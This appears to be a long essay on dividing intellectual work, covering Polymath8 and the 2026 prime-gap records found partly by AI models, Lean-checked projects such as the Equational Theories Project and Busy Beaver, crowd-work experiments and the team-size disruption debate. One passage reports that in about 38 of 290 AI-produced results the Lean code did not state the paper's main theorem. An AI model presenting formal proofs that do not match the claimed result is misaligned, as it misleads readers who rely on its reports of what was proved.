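The participants decided to start a second phase, Polymath8b, and Maynard, who had mostly worked alone before, joined. He posted several half-formed ideas. He later thought some of them were stupid, but he believed the useful ones helped more than a finished idea would have a few days later. He also sent his computer code to Pace Nielsen, who says this persuaded him to become fully active. The group cut the bound from 600 to 300 by making the code more efficient and running it on more powerful computers.

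Some of the remaining progress needed a new idea. The group was also trying to improve Maynard's bound of 12, which assumes an unproved conjecture about the distribution of primes. To do so, it had to raise a measure of the sieve's efficiency above 2. Over several weeks the measure rose from 1.845 to 1.937 to 1.951, but the bound stayed at 12. The participants then "stumbled upon" a trick that allowed a slightly wider choice of formulas, which raised the measure to 2.018 and lowered the bound to 8. Further work, assuming a stronger conjecture, lowered it to 6, the smallest bound that sieve methods alone can give.

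Some of these techniques also helped with the bound that doesn't depend on unproved assumptions. In 2014 the group proved that a card with 50 holes is enough, and the narrowest such card is 246 wide. Broughan, in *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, quotes the number theorist Andrew Granville, who attributes this bound to combining Zhang's method with Maynard's. But Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, says that the proof uses only the older theorem of Bombieri and Vinogradov. The group had struggled to apply its own stronger estimates to pairs of primes, although they did help with larger clusters.

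### One mind or many

Maynard's success looks like a case of one person outdoing a group, although the group reduced the bound by a much larger factor. It divided Zhang's bound by about 15,000, and Maynard divided the group's by about eight. But Zhang had left a lot of room for improvement, whereas Maynard changed the method and reached a result that the group might never have reached by improving each step of Zhang's proof, however many people had joined.

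Dividing the work into successive steps probably made such a change harder to see. Each group worked on improving its own step, so none had a particular reason to ask whether the earlier steps were necessary. The project's stated aim was to understand Zhang's argument and get the best bound from it, and it did that well.

However, Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions, though without Maynard's exact numbers. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* describes Tao's result as slightly weaker. Mathematicians would probably have had the new method soon even if Maynard had not returned to his old idea. This makes Maynard less indispensable, but it is not evidence that a crowd could have replaced him, because the other person who found the idea was Tao. Tao had spent much of the summer working with the group on the sieve, the step that both men changed. This work could have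 helped him find the idea, although he does not say that it did.

Some people had objected at the start that a prominent project might scare others away from the subject. Tao replies that many other papers on prime gaps appeared in the following months, including Maynard's. Maynard's account partly supports the objection, since he had meant to stay away from the problem. If he had been a little more cautious, the project might have delayed his discovery, which surpassed the project's results.

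Kowalski makes the best case for the group's work. He agrees with a colleague, Régis de la Bretèche, that Polymath8 brought together what might have been many small papers, each making a minor improvement to Zhang's argument. Those papers would have come out much more slowly, and some might never have been written after Maynard's breakthrough. By this account, the group quickly collected improvements that were within reach of existing methods.

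### The record after 246

The bound of 246 lasted for twelve years but no longer stands. Several lower ones appeared within a week in 2026:

| Bound | Date on the paper | Who found the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 30 August | OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra |
| 240 | 31 August | Julia Stadlmann, without AI |
| 236 | 1 September | Shiva Kintali, with several AI systems |
| 212 | 3 September | A team at the company Axiom Math |
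| 182 | 4 September | GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Romyar Sharifi |

The bound of 212 comes from *A new bound for small gaps between primes*, by Charton, Hong and colleagues, who built on Stadlmann's work. The bound of 182 comes from Sharifi's *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026). In October, *Clusters of primes revisited* (2026) mentioned several further preprints with improved bounds.

Stadlmann spent two years on her proof. According to 梦晨, she had been working on a stronger result, but posted what she had when she heard that OpenAI was about to publish. She reduced the number of holes from 50 to 49, and wrote that her method could probably do better with more time and computing power.

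The OpenAI result began with Weijie Su, a statistician at the company who knew only basic analytic number theory and wanted to test the model. In the interview *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), he says he started on 15 August. The model first reached 240, then got to 188 fairly quickly, and the last step to 186 took the most work. Su did not need five groups of specialists, but the model could use their published work. He does not consider 186 a major breakthrough, because the proof keeps the existing sieve method and makes better use of it.

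Both Stadlmann and the model used the Polymath estimates that Maynard had bypassed. Those estimates allow more freedom in choosing the starting points, but only for certain divisors, and in 2014 that restriction outweighed the added freedom. Stadlmann combined the estimates with the older theorem, using each where it worked best. As OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* notes, the Polymath8b paper had proposed using a stronger form of the estimates, but warned that the integrals would be hard to evaluate with around 50 holes. Stadlmann faced similar integrals in 49 variables and found a way to replace them with matrix multiplication, though the calculation could still take her computer days.

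## Mathematics projects checked by computer

A *proof assistant* is a program that can do much of the checking that Kowalski did by hand for Polymath8. A contributor writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already checked. The author's reputation does not affect whether the program accepts the proof.

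Human referees are less thorough than computer checks. The mathematician Zeilberger (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's formal version of one of his papers exposed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma. The lemma was true and the mistake was easy to fix, but the referees had missed it, probably because they believed the lemma and read the passage a bit too quickly.

In 2014, on a panel of prize-winning mathematicians, Terence Tao predicted that mathematicians might one day work on projects with hundreds of other people and have computers check the results. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) reports that his predictions met with the most disbelief.

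### Handing out a proof by hand

Tao organised such a project in November 2023 to formalise the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa theorem, which he, Gowers and two colleagues had just proved. The theorem concerns sets whose elements have unusually few different pairwise sums. For example, the numbers 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums, while ten numbers picked at random from a large range usually have close to 55. The theorem shows, in a related setting, that a set with few sums must closely resemble a very regular one.

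The proof already existed on paper, so the task was to translate it into Lean. Tao wrote a *blueprint*, a document in ordinary mathematical language that breaks the proof into definitions and small lemmas. It sketches a proof of each lemma and links each definition and lemma to its Lean version. Software turns the blueprint into a graph that shows which lemmas depend on which, with colours marking the finished ones.

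Once a lemma's statement was fixed, contributors could use it in other proofs before anyone had proved it in Lean. For example, much of the argument relied on a quantity called the Ruzsa distance, and the organisers suggested that people could start on some of those parts before it had a working definition, by temporarily assuming a few facts about it. Tao called the effect "decoupling". People could prove a lemma without understanding the whole proof, and mathematicians who did understand it could improve the blueprint without knowing how Lean worked.

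Tao divided up the lemmas by posting lists of unfinished tasks on Lean's chat forum, where people claimed them on a first-come, first-served basis. He wrote each person's name beside their task and removed it if they gave up. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Equational Theories Project* that this took organisers a lot of time. Tao (2023) considered the blueprint as important as the Lean code, and said he could write it in advance only because the proof was fairly short and elementary. He thought a larger project would need a significant group of people just to develop the blueprint.

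### Twenty-two million questions

In September 2024 Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to answer a very large number of small questions about *magmas*, rather than to translate an existing proof. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The integers form a magma under either addition or subtraction.

An *equational law* is an equation that has to hold whichever elements you put into it. Two familiar ones are

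- commutativity: x ◇ y = y ◇ x
- associativity: x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z

Addition satisfies both and subtraction satisfies neither. One law *implies* another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The law x ◇ y = z ◇ w, for example, makes every combination give the same result, so it implies commutativity.

To show that one law does not imply another, you need only one magma that satisfies the first law and breaks the second. The game of rock, paper, scissors does this for commutativity and associativity. Let x ◇ y be the winner when x plays y, or the shared choice if they draw:

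| ◇ | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | Rock |
| Paper | Paper | Paper | Scissors |
| Scissors | Rock | Scissors | Scissors |

The operation is commutative because the order of the players doesn't matter, but it is not associative. If rock plays paper and the winner plays scissors, scissors wins. If paper plays scissors first and the winner plays rock, rock wins.

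The Equational Theories Project studied the 4,694 equational laws that use a binary operation ◇ at most four times, counting laws that differ only trivially as one. Each law could imply any of the other 4,693, which makes 22,028,942 possible implications. More than fifty people contributed, and on 14 April 2025 they finished proving or refuting all of these implications in the proof assistant Lean. About 37% are true.

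### Making one answer settle many others

The contributors could answer many of the 22 million questions without a separate proof for each, because implication is *transitive*, meaning that if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The project found 1,496 laws equivalent to x = y, which holds only if the magma has at most one element. If you arrange these laws in a circle and prove that each implies the next, those 1,496 proofs establish all 2,236,520 implications among them.

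One refutation can yield others in a similar way. Suppose A implies B, and a magma satisfies A but not C. That magma must also satisfy B, so B does not imply C either.

*Duality* comes from swapping the two inputs of every operation. The law x = x ◇ y means that the operation always returns its first input, and its mirror image, x = y ◇ x, means that it always returns its second. Any implication between two laws also holds between their mirror images, so proving or disproving one implication settles the other.

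With these shortcuts, contributors had to directly prove only 10,657 implications and directly refute another 586,925. These 597,582 results make up 2.7% of the total.

Computers found most of the counterexamples. One search tried all 4.3 billion magmas with two to four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time. Of these, 524 were enough to refute over 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. There are about 70 million times as many magmas with five elements, too many to test them all.

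People instead looked for kinds of magma that were likely to be useful. For example, one such magma shows that the law x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y) does not imply x = x ◇ x. It consists of the numbers from 0 to 10, with x ◇ y defined as the remainder when x + 7y is divided by 11. Working outwards from the innermost brackets, you get x + 7y, then 8x + 7y, then 8x + 14y, which has the same remainder as 8x + 3y. Combining y with this gives 56x + 22y, whose remainder is x, so the first law holds. The second law fails because 1 ◇ 1 is 8.

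Contributors divided the work more by method than by question. A computer can try thousands of formulas of a given type, so someone who thought of a new type could test it against every question still open. Others found better ways to use *automated theorem provers*, programs that search for proofs on their own.

### Claim, submit, check and merge

Suppose a contributor finds a table of six elements that refutes thirty implications. She describes it on the chat forum, and an organiser adds a task to the project's public list. She claims the task by leaving a comment, and a script stops anyone else from claiming it at the same time. She writes the table in Lean, using a command that lets one theorem record all thirty refutations, and submits it as a pull request. The project's servers automatically check that everything still compiles, and two other programs recheck the proofs. After a maintainer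 reviews the code, it becomes part of the main repository.

The scripts did the bookkeeping that Tao had done by hand, and Lean did the checking that human moderators had done in the earlier blog projects. Bolan and colleagues say human checking would have been impossible with more than twenty million statements. A project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem later adopted the same system, though an AI model completed the formalisation first, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026).

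Maintainers still reviewed all the code, as they do in open-source software. Lean checked the logic of each proof, but maintainers had to check the definitions, the supporting scripts and whether the proof would still work after a software update. Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers to the senior researchers who run a large experiment, because they needed to understand both the mathematics and the software and spent most of their time organising other people's work.

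### The work that did not spread evenly

The idea for this problem came from a question on a mathematics website about whether any law lies between two others. Tao and the other organisers chose it partly because it suited a crowd and computers. The project's success therefore shows what a large group can do with a problem that comes in millions of separate pieces, but it is much weaker evidence about mathematics in general. People have chosen the problems in newer projects too. In *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, Araújo, Hůla and colleagues used AI agents to build a similar catalogue of small algebraic structures, but people chose which structures to work on.

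Slightly changing the problem can also remove the difficult cases. *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026) applies the same idea to a more restricted kind of magma, for which a computer could automatically find a finite counterexample to every false implication.

A few people also made the early design decisions, and some of their mistakes lasted. They developed a theory of one type of magma before realising that Lean's main library already had it, and by then they thought replacing their version was not worth the effort. They also put the whole initial list of equations into one file, which made some files far too large. Bolan and colleagues blame such problems partly on having too few maintainers at the start, and recommend appointing a team before inviting contributors. The risk is greater in a larger project. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*,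 Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that formalising mathematics badly on a huge scale would probably do lasting damage.

Perhaps two dozen refutations each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest, showing that law 1729 does not imply law 817, took several months and combined many of the project's methods. Its Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines. Several people wrote parts of it, so even this problem could be partly divided once somebody knew what to construct.

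### The last finite case

The project also asked which implications hold if the magma has to be finite. This can change the answer because a function from a finite set to itself that reaches every element never sends two elements to the same place. On an infinite set, it can. For example, halving a whole number and rounding down reaches every whole number, but sends both 4 and 5 to 2.

In early December 2024, about ten weeks after the project began, only one finite implication remained unknown, apart from its mirror image. It was whether law 677 implies law 255:

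- law 677: x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y))
- law 255: x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x

Contributors had already refuted the implication for infinite magmas. The discussion of the finite case, which began with Tao's post *FINITE* (2024), looked more like Polymath1 than like the rest of the project. On its third day, Jose Brox posted a computer-generated proof that the implication holds under an extra condition. Tao asked for a version that people could understand. Matthew Bolan explained the main steps within an hour, and Tao simplified them six minutes later. This showed that a counterexample must contain an element x for which no y satisfies y ◇ x = x. Nobody could have listed these steps as tasks in advance, because each one came from reading the previous message.

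At the start, one participant knew of only four interesting magmas that satisfied law 677. The group spent the next year writing search programs and finding ways to combine small examples into larger ones. By January 2026 they knew of examples of 37 different sizes up to 100, but all of them satisfied law 255.

On 7 December 2026 somebody announced a counterexample with 377 elements, and within hours there were others with as few as 197. David Roberts reported the news in *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (2026) on his blog, theHigherGeometer. He says AI made the discovery possible, after people had spent a long time experimenting and collecting examples. It is unclear how much the AI relied on their work.

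A computer can test law 677 in a magma of 197 elements almost instantly by trying 38,809 pairs. Finding the magma took two years, about ten times as long as the project had needed to settle every other finite implication. Far fewer people were working on it by then, but fifty people probably would not have finished it in a fifth of the time.

### The Busy Beaver Challenge

The Equational Theories Project used the proof assistant Lean from the beginning. The Busy Beaver Challenge started without one, and one contributor later used Coq, now called Rocq, to combine its work.

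A *Turing machine* is a very simple computer that moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. It has a few internal states, and for each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies whether to write a 0 or a 1, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. If the machine reaches an empty entry in the table, it stops. BB(5) is the largest number of steps that a five-state machine can take and still eventually stop, starting from a tape of all 0s.

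In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the record required showing that every five-state machine still running after that many steps will run forever. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every machine, whether it will run forever.

A five-state table has ten places and 21 ways to fill each, counting leaving it empty. That makes 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion machines. Most do not need separate attention. If the first instruction makes a machine move right forever without changing state, for example, the other nine places never matter, and one argument deals with about 794 billion machines. Machines that differ only in the names of their states also count as one. This leaves 181,385,789, which fall into a few broad classes:

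| What the machine does | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Stops | Run it and count the steps |
| Repeats the same behaviour forever | Find the repetition |
| Keeps changing, but in a way a program can describe | Show that it can never leave the situations described |
| Fits no general method | Write a separate proof |

The third class includes a machine that keeps adding 1s to the end of a row. Its tape never looks the same twice, but it always contains a row of 1s with blank space ahead, and every such situation leads to another. Contributors wrote programs called *deciders* to recognise such patterns. One person's decider could settle millions of machines, leaving everyone else to work on the rest.

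Tristan Stérin set up the project's website in 2022. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 400 people have exchanged 135,000 messages on the project's chat server. Most contributors were programmers or students with no university post. One person or a small group usually made a discovery and then shared it with everyone. The website showed how many machines remained, which encouraged people to continue, but many newcomers found the discussions overwhelming. As in Polymath1, some people had to spend time keeping track of what the group had learned.

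### Thirteen machines and one final proof

None of the deciders could resolve 13 of the machines. One behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. Another needed its own research article, and its formal proof is almost 7,000 lines long. Maja Kądziołka, working with Jason Yuen, supplied formal proofs for 12 of the 13.

Much of this work built on a program that Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published in 2003. He said it left only 43 five-state machines unsolved. All 13 of the final exceptions were either on his list or among those he said he had solved by hand. A simplified and improved version of his main technique eventually settled more than 99.87% of the machines that do not simply loop. But his program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code, so others could not easily tell whether it was right. The crowd therefore added proofs for the last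 few machines and a reason to trust the answers for the others.

At first, the project accepted a decider only if someone else had independently reproduced it and got the same results, and its author had supplied a written proof that it was correct. Contributors generally believed that Coq would be too slow to go through every machine.

In spring 2024 a contributor using the name mxdys surprised the group by releasing a Coq proof that combined two years of its work, including Kądziołka's proofs, with new deciders that mxdys had devised. Nobody had assigned mxdys the job of bringing the work together. The first version of the proof took about 13 hours to run on an ordinary laptop.

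Anyone could check the Busy Beaver proof by running it in Coq, so people could accept it without knowing who mxdys was, whereas the maintainer of XZ Utils had to trust Jia Tan. Coq experts still joined the project to review the proof, partly to make sure that it did not exploit a bug in Coq.

### What people still have to check

A proof assistant checks a proof of whatever statement it is given, which may be the wrong statement. Suppose a student wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but accidentally defines a prime as any odd number. Lean would then accept a one-line proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number.

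People therefore have to read the main statement and every definition it relies on. The Busy Beaver proof makes this easy by putting them in a separate file of 121 lines, which readers can follow without knowing Coq. They can leave the computer to check the other 27,000 or so lines, and another 10,000 from Kądziołka's work.

Readers also have to compare the formal statement with the paper's own. This check has become more necessary now that AI systems write formal proofs. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

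Some of a project's work may also happen outside the proof assistant. In the Equational Theories Project, Lean checked the 597,582 direct results, but ordinary programs used transitivity and duality to work out the remaining 97%. A bug in one of these programs could have produced a wrong answer that Lean did not check. Other programs listed the questions still open, and Bolan and colleagues point out that a simple indexing error there could have led people to work on nonsense.

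Finally, the proof assistant may have bugs. Lean limits the danger by having a small core program, the *kernel*, recheck whatever the more complicated parts produce. But in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a bug outside the kernel to make Lean display a few meaningless lines as a valid proof of the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that the kernel has had a bug too. The Equational Theories Project guarded against such bugs by running a second, separately written checker, since two independent programs are unlikely to accept the same false proof.

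## Experiments and statistics on splitting work

Famous projects are a biased sample. Historians write about Bletchley Park and the Manhattan Project largely because those projects succeeded. If other wartime projects had used the same methods and failed, few people would study them, and the methods would seem more effective than they were. The Polymath wiki is unusual in listing its stalled projects beside the successful ones.

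People also tend to pick problems that they expect to split well, as Tao did with the 22 million questions about magmas.

Counting a person's contributions also doesn't show how much a project needed them, because that depends on what would have happened without them. Apache's core developers wrote most of its code, but others might have written it if they had not. By contrast, one reader's comment led Tao to solve the Erdős discrepancy problem, and he might have missed the connection without it.

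Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers choose the task in advance and can compare different ways of doing it. Large samples of ordinary work also help because they include forgotten projects.

### Programming in relay

In late 2018 Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment with Ought, a research organisation, to see whether people could solve a problem when none of them had time to understand all of it. Goldhaber and Evans describe it in *Solving math problems by relay*. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. After ten minutes the player had to stop, and a stranger took over the code and a shared document of notes. The relay continued until somebody got the right answer or no more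 players came.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so individuals could probably have solved many of the problems in the same time. But the players were spread unevenly, and 15 problems got five turns or fewer.

One player recalled opening some problems and finding ten pages of notes with no clear next step. Reading the notes could take the full ten minutes. The same player made more progress when someone had left a job that did not require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

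Reading time can make a relay much slower than one person. Suppose a problem takes eight minutes to understand and another 30 to solve. One person finishes in 38 minutes. In a relay with ten-minute turns, each player has only two minutes left after reading, so the job takes 15 players and 150 minutes. If the notes grow until they take ten minutes to read, the relay stops making progress, however many players join it.

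The longest relay had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9. Their program recorded which digits each number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. A player had to understand both the problem and the code to find it, and the ten minutes each player had was too short for that.

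Players did invent ways to help their successors. They labelled notes, crossed out dead ends and sometimes spent a whole turn tidying the document. In at least one document they proposed making tidying a regular job, which would have given the relay a kind of integrator.

Goldhaber and Evans warn that the players were inexperienced and might have improved with practice. They also did not properly compare the players with people working alone. Only one person worked on a problem at a time, so the experiment tested how well people can hand over unfinished work, not how much faster they are when working in parallel.

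### Small jobs for strangers

Crowd-work researchers have had more success with tasks whose pieces depend less on one another. In 2011 a group at Carnegie Mellon University built CrowdForge, a system that splits a large task into small jobs for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people earn a few cents per job.

To write an article about New York City, one worker made an outline, several others each found a fact for each section, and another turned those facts into a paragraph. The system then put the paragraphs one after another. The researchers also paid eight workers to write a whole article alone, for about the same money as a group received:

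| | Groups | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 5 | 8 |
| Average cost | $3.26 | $3.05 |
| Average length | 658 words | 393 words |
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.01 | 3.75 |

The groups' articles were longer, and other workers rated them slightly higher and more consistently. The sample was small. A guide to a city is also close to the best case for division, because a paragraph about the subway hardly affects one about museums. Even so, one bad outline spoiled everything that came after it. The researchers then asked 20 people to write outlines for a different article, and another 20 to combine three of these outlines into one. Judges preferred the combined version 61% of the time, so adding an integrator helped even when that person was another stranger.

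The group also tried to turn a scientific paper into a news story, which was harder because people who read only part of the paper could miss its point. Two professional journalists helped decide what the story should contain, and the researchers redesigned some steps several times. The finished process had 31 kinds of job and cost about $100. On a scale of 1 to 7, experts gave the best opening paragraph 6.25 and the worst 1.25. None of the openings or summaries mentioned one of the paper's important findings, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular, though the paper's author said many real reporters had missed it too.

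The workers did most of the writing, but the researchers and journalists had planned the work. A good plan can also help skilled people work faster. In a later experiment at Stanford, 22 freelance designers, user researchers and web developers formed six teams to turn napkin sketches into prototypes. Teams that received a planned sequence of tasks needed about 13 hours of work on average, while teams that organised themselves needed nearly 24. Six teams is a small sample, but the slowest team with a plan still used fewer hours than the fastest team without one.

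Daniela Retelny, who presented that experiment, later argued with Valentine and Bernstein in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2018) that a fixed workflow constrains complex work because nobody can foresee every problem. If someone early in the sequence drops out, everybody after them has to wait. A designer may finish a layout before anyone discovers that the programmer can't build it. Workers also concentrate on their own step, and may be unable to change the plan even when they see a better one. People who have roles instead of fixed steps can talk to each other and change the plan.

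Workflows can leave room for changing the plan. In another experiment, workers on Mechanical Turk wrote short stories by alternating between choosing a broad goal for improving the draft and breaking that goal into small edits. Their stories were better than those from a workflow in which people simply kept revising. The workers repeatedly did some of the architect's work as the story changed. This fits Raveendran and colleagues' argument that people discover the tasks in new kinds of work only as they go.

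### Do small teams have the new ideas?

These experiments used problems that somebody already knew how to solve. Statistics on scientific papers might show whether large groups are also good at producing new ideas. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. It used the *disruption index*, which measures whether later authors cite a work instead of its predecessors or together with them.

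Suppose a chemist publishes a paper on batteries that cites two earlier papers. Ten later papers then cite some of this work:

- Five cite the chemist's paper but neither of the earlier ones.
- Two cite the chemist's paper and at least one of the earlier ones.
- Three cite only the earlier ones.

If a, b and c are the numbers in these groups, the index is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

The score here is (5 − 2) / 10, or 0.3. A score of 1 means that everyone cites the new paper but not the work it built on. A score of −1 means that everyone cites both, which suggests that the new paper developed an existing idea.

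A 2017 preprint of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, found that people writing alone were as likely as teams of five to produce a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to produce one among the 5% most disruptive. Teams of ten were 50% more likely than individuals to produce a highly cited paper, but very unlikely to produce a highly disruptive one. Small teams also built on older and less popular work, and other scientists took longer to notice their results.

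Part of the difference arises because different scientists work on different subjects. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes and controlled for topic, nearly two thirds of the effect remained. But small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams, which would be surprising if coordination inside large teams were the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or that a team with a grant feels bound to its original plan.

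In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, James Evans, one of the three researchers, recommends funding many small and largely separate efforts, as a venture capitalist would, and expecting most of them to fail.

### The argument over reference lists

Critics object that the disruption index depends heavily on how many works a paper cites. Suppose the chemist adds a popular textbook to the reference list. One of the five papers that seemed to cite only the chemist's work also cites the textbook, so it moves to the second group. Ten other papers cite the textbook but not the chemist, so they join the third group. The index is now (4 − 3) / (4 + 3 + 13), or 0.05, although the discovery has not changed.

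This matters because reference lists have grown over time and large teams tend to have longer ones. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, report that the average paper in the journal Nature cited seven works in 1970 and 51 in 2020. They analysed 7.8 million articles, allowing for the number of references and citations. The effect of team size was tiny and changed from negative to positive at eight or more authors. They also note that most papers score close to zero, so a very small change in the index can greatly change a paper's rank, which is the measure used in much of the original study.

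Defenders of the original result replied that Petersen's group had counted citations over too short a period, only the first five years after a paper's publication. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) got the same result as Petersen's group with a five-year limit, but found that larger teams scored lower when they counted ten years or more. They think small teams' most original work takes longer to attract attention.

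But the time limit does not explain everything. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until their lists were about as long as those of single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years, 30 years or without limit. They warn that deleting references changes more than the length of the list, so the test checks the index but does not show what causes disruption.

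They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. If you choose one Nobel Prize-winning paper and one ordinary paper at random, the new index scores the Nobel paper higher 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old index.

The same month, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index gives high scores to work that is important but not disruptive. Their example is a 1995 paper on Bose-Einstein condensation, a state in which very cold atoms behave like a single quantum object. Another group had just made a condensate with rubidium, and this paper reported making a much larger one with sodium. The work earned a share of a Nobel Prize for extending a discovery. The paper scores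 −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one.

The new score is high because most works in a reference list have few citations. Suppose a famous paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. Even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the famous paper, at least 900 papers cite the famous paper but not the reference. The score for that pair is therefore at least (900 − 100) / 1,000, or 0.8. Averaging over many such references hides the one or two works that the paper mainly built on. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that scored below zero on the old index, 106 scored above zero on the new one.

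Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references. Larger teams, especially those with ten or more authors, were still more likely to write papers with the lowest 5% of scores on the old index, which are papers that strongly develop earlier work. This is good evidence that reference lists don't explain the whole pattern, but it doesn't show that large teams are less likely to write the most disruptive papers.

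The dispute is therefore unsettled, and the answer depends on the measure, as it did for the size of open-source software teams. Nobody assigned the scientists to teams at random either. A physicist with a strange new theory may write alone because nobody else believes it, while one testing a known theory may need a hundred colleagues to run the detector. The number of authors also doesn't show how they divided the thinking. One member of a ten-person team may have had the main idea, and a sole author may have got theirs from a colleague.

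### Multiple discovery

A project depended on the person who had its founding idea if no one else could have had it, but losing that person would have made little difference if others were about to have the same idea. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are inventions inevitable?", an article listing about 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently.

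Frequent multiple discoveries are a sign that individuals are replaceable, at least by others with similar training. Suppose ten people are working on a problem and each independently has a 20% chance of solving it this year. There is an 89% chance that at least one will succeed and a 62% chance that two or more will. If one of the ten gives up, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only to 87%.

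The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. One possible explanation is that publication makes everyone else stop looking. Many people had the same idea before Merton, and Merton (1963) lists scientists, historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among those who had pointed out multiple discoveries over the previous century and a half.

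*Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog post, describes the example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other people later rediscovered them. This is close to an experiment in removing a discoverer, and it shows that Cavendish was replaceable, though replacing him could take a long time. He had found a form of Ohm's law, which relates electric current to voltage, by the early 1780s, but Georg Ohm did not publish it until 1827. One person can therefore make a discovery decades sooner, even if others would inevitably have made it in the long run.

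A list of multiple discoveries also leaves out discoveries made only once, so it cannot show what share of all discoveries were multiple. Merton suggested that the single discoveries would have been multiples too, but this is hard to test because nobody can see whether someone else would have made a discovery if the first person had not.

The main objection is that historians can easily count two similar discoveries as the same one. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley both produced oxygen in the 1770s, but they explained it with a theory of burning that turned out to be wrong. Antoine Lavoisier recognised it as an element and used it to replace that theory. Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen if that means producing the gas, but not if it means understanding what the gas was.

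The same question arises for Maynard and Tao, whose results on prime gaps were similar but not identical.

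## Whether the human record applies to many copies of an AI system

In most of the human projects, a few people decided how to divide the work or joined the pieces together, and everyone else depended on them. If many copies of an AI system worked together on a hard problem, they might need integrators too. Adding copies would then help only as long as the integrators could keep up.

The limits seen in human projects would apply to many copies of an AI system only if they came from the work and not from the people doing it. Los Alamos could not measure reactor-made plutonium before a reactor had made some, and different staff would have had to wait just as long. But Torvalds is hard to replace partly because few people have his experience, whereas every copy of an AI model has the same training.

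The copies in the cases below are *agents*, meaning AI models that work towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

### Why copies might escape the limits

In a January 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a company whose workers and managers were all AIs would grow, coordinate and improve differently from existing firms. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes his complaint that most people think about how smart each AI will be and overlook "the collective advantages AIs will have". AIs are digital, so firms can copy, merge and scale them very quickly.

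Several problems of the human projects would be smaller for a team of AI copies. Brooks's newcomers each had to learn the technology before they could help, but a new copy starts with everything the model learned in training. The Mathematical Tables Project had only a few mathematicians for its hundreds of human computers, while every member of a team of copies could be a mathematician. Gowers needed special rules to get mathematicians to share half-formed ideas, but copies have no careers to protect, and an operator can simply instruct them to share theirs.

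Any copy could also act as the integrator. Nobody could copy Oppenheimer, but if one agent has read every part of a project, its operator can save the agent's state and start ten more agents from it.

Copying an integrator gives a project more time for reading and judging, but somebody would still have to make those ten integrators' judgments consistent. Suppose the Linux kernel had two copies of Torvalds. One accepts a change to how the kernel manages memory, and the other accepts a driver that relies on the old behaviour. The two changes together crash the computer, even though each decision made sense alone.

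### Why they might not

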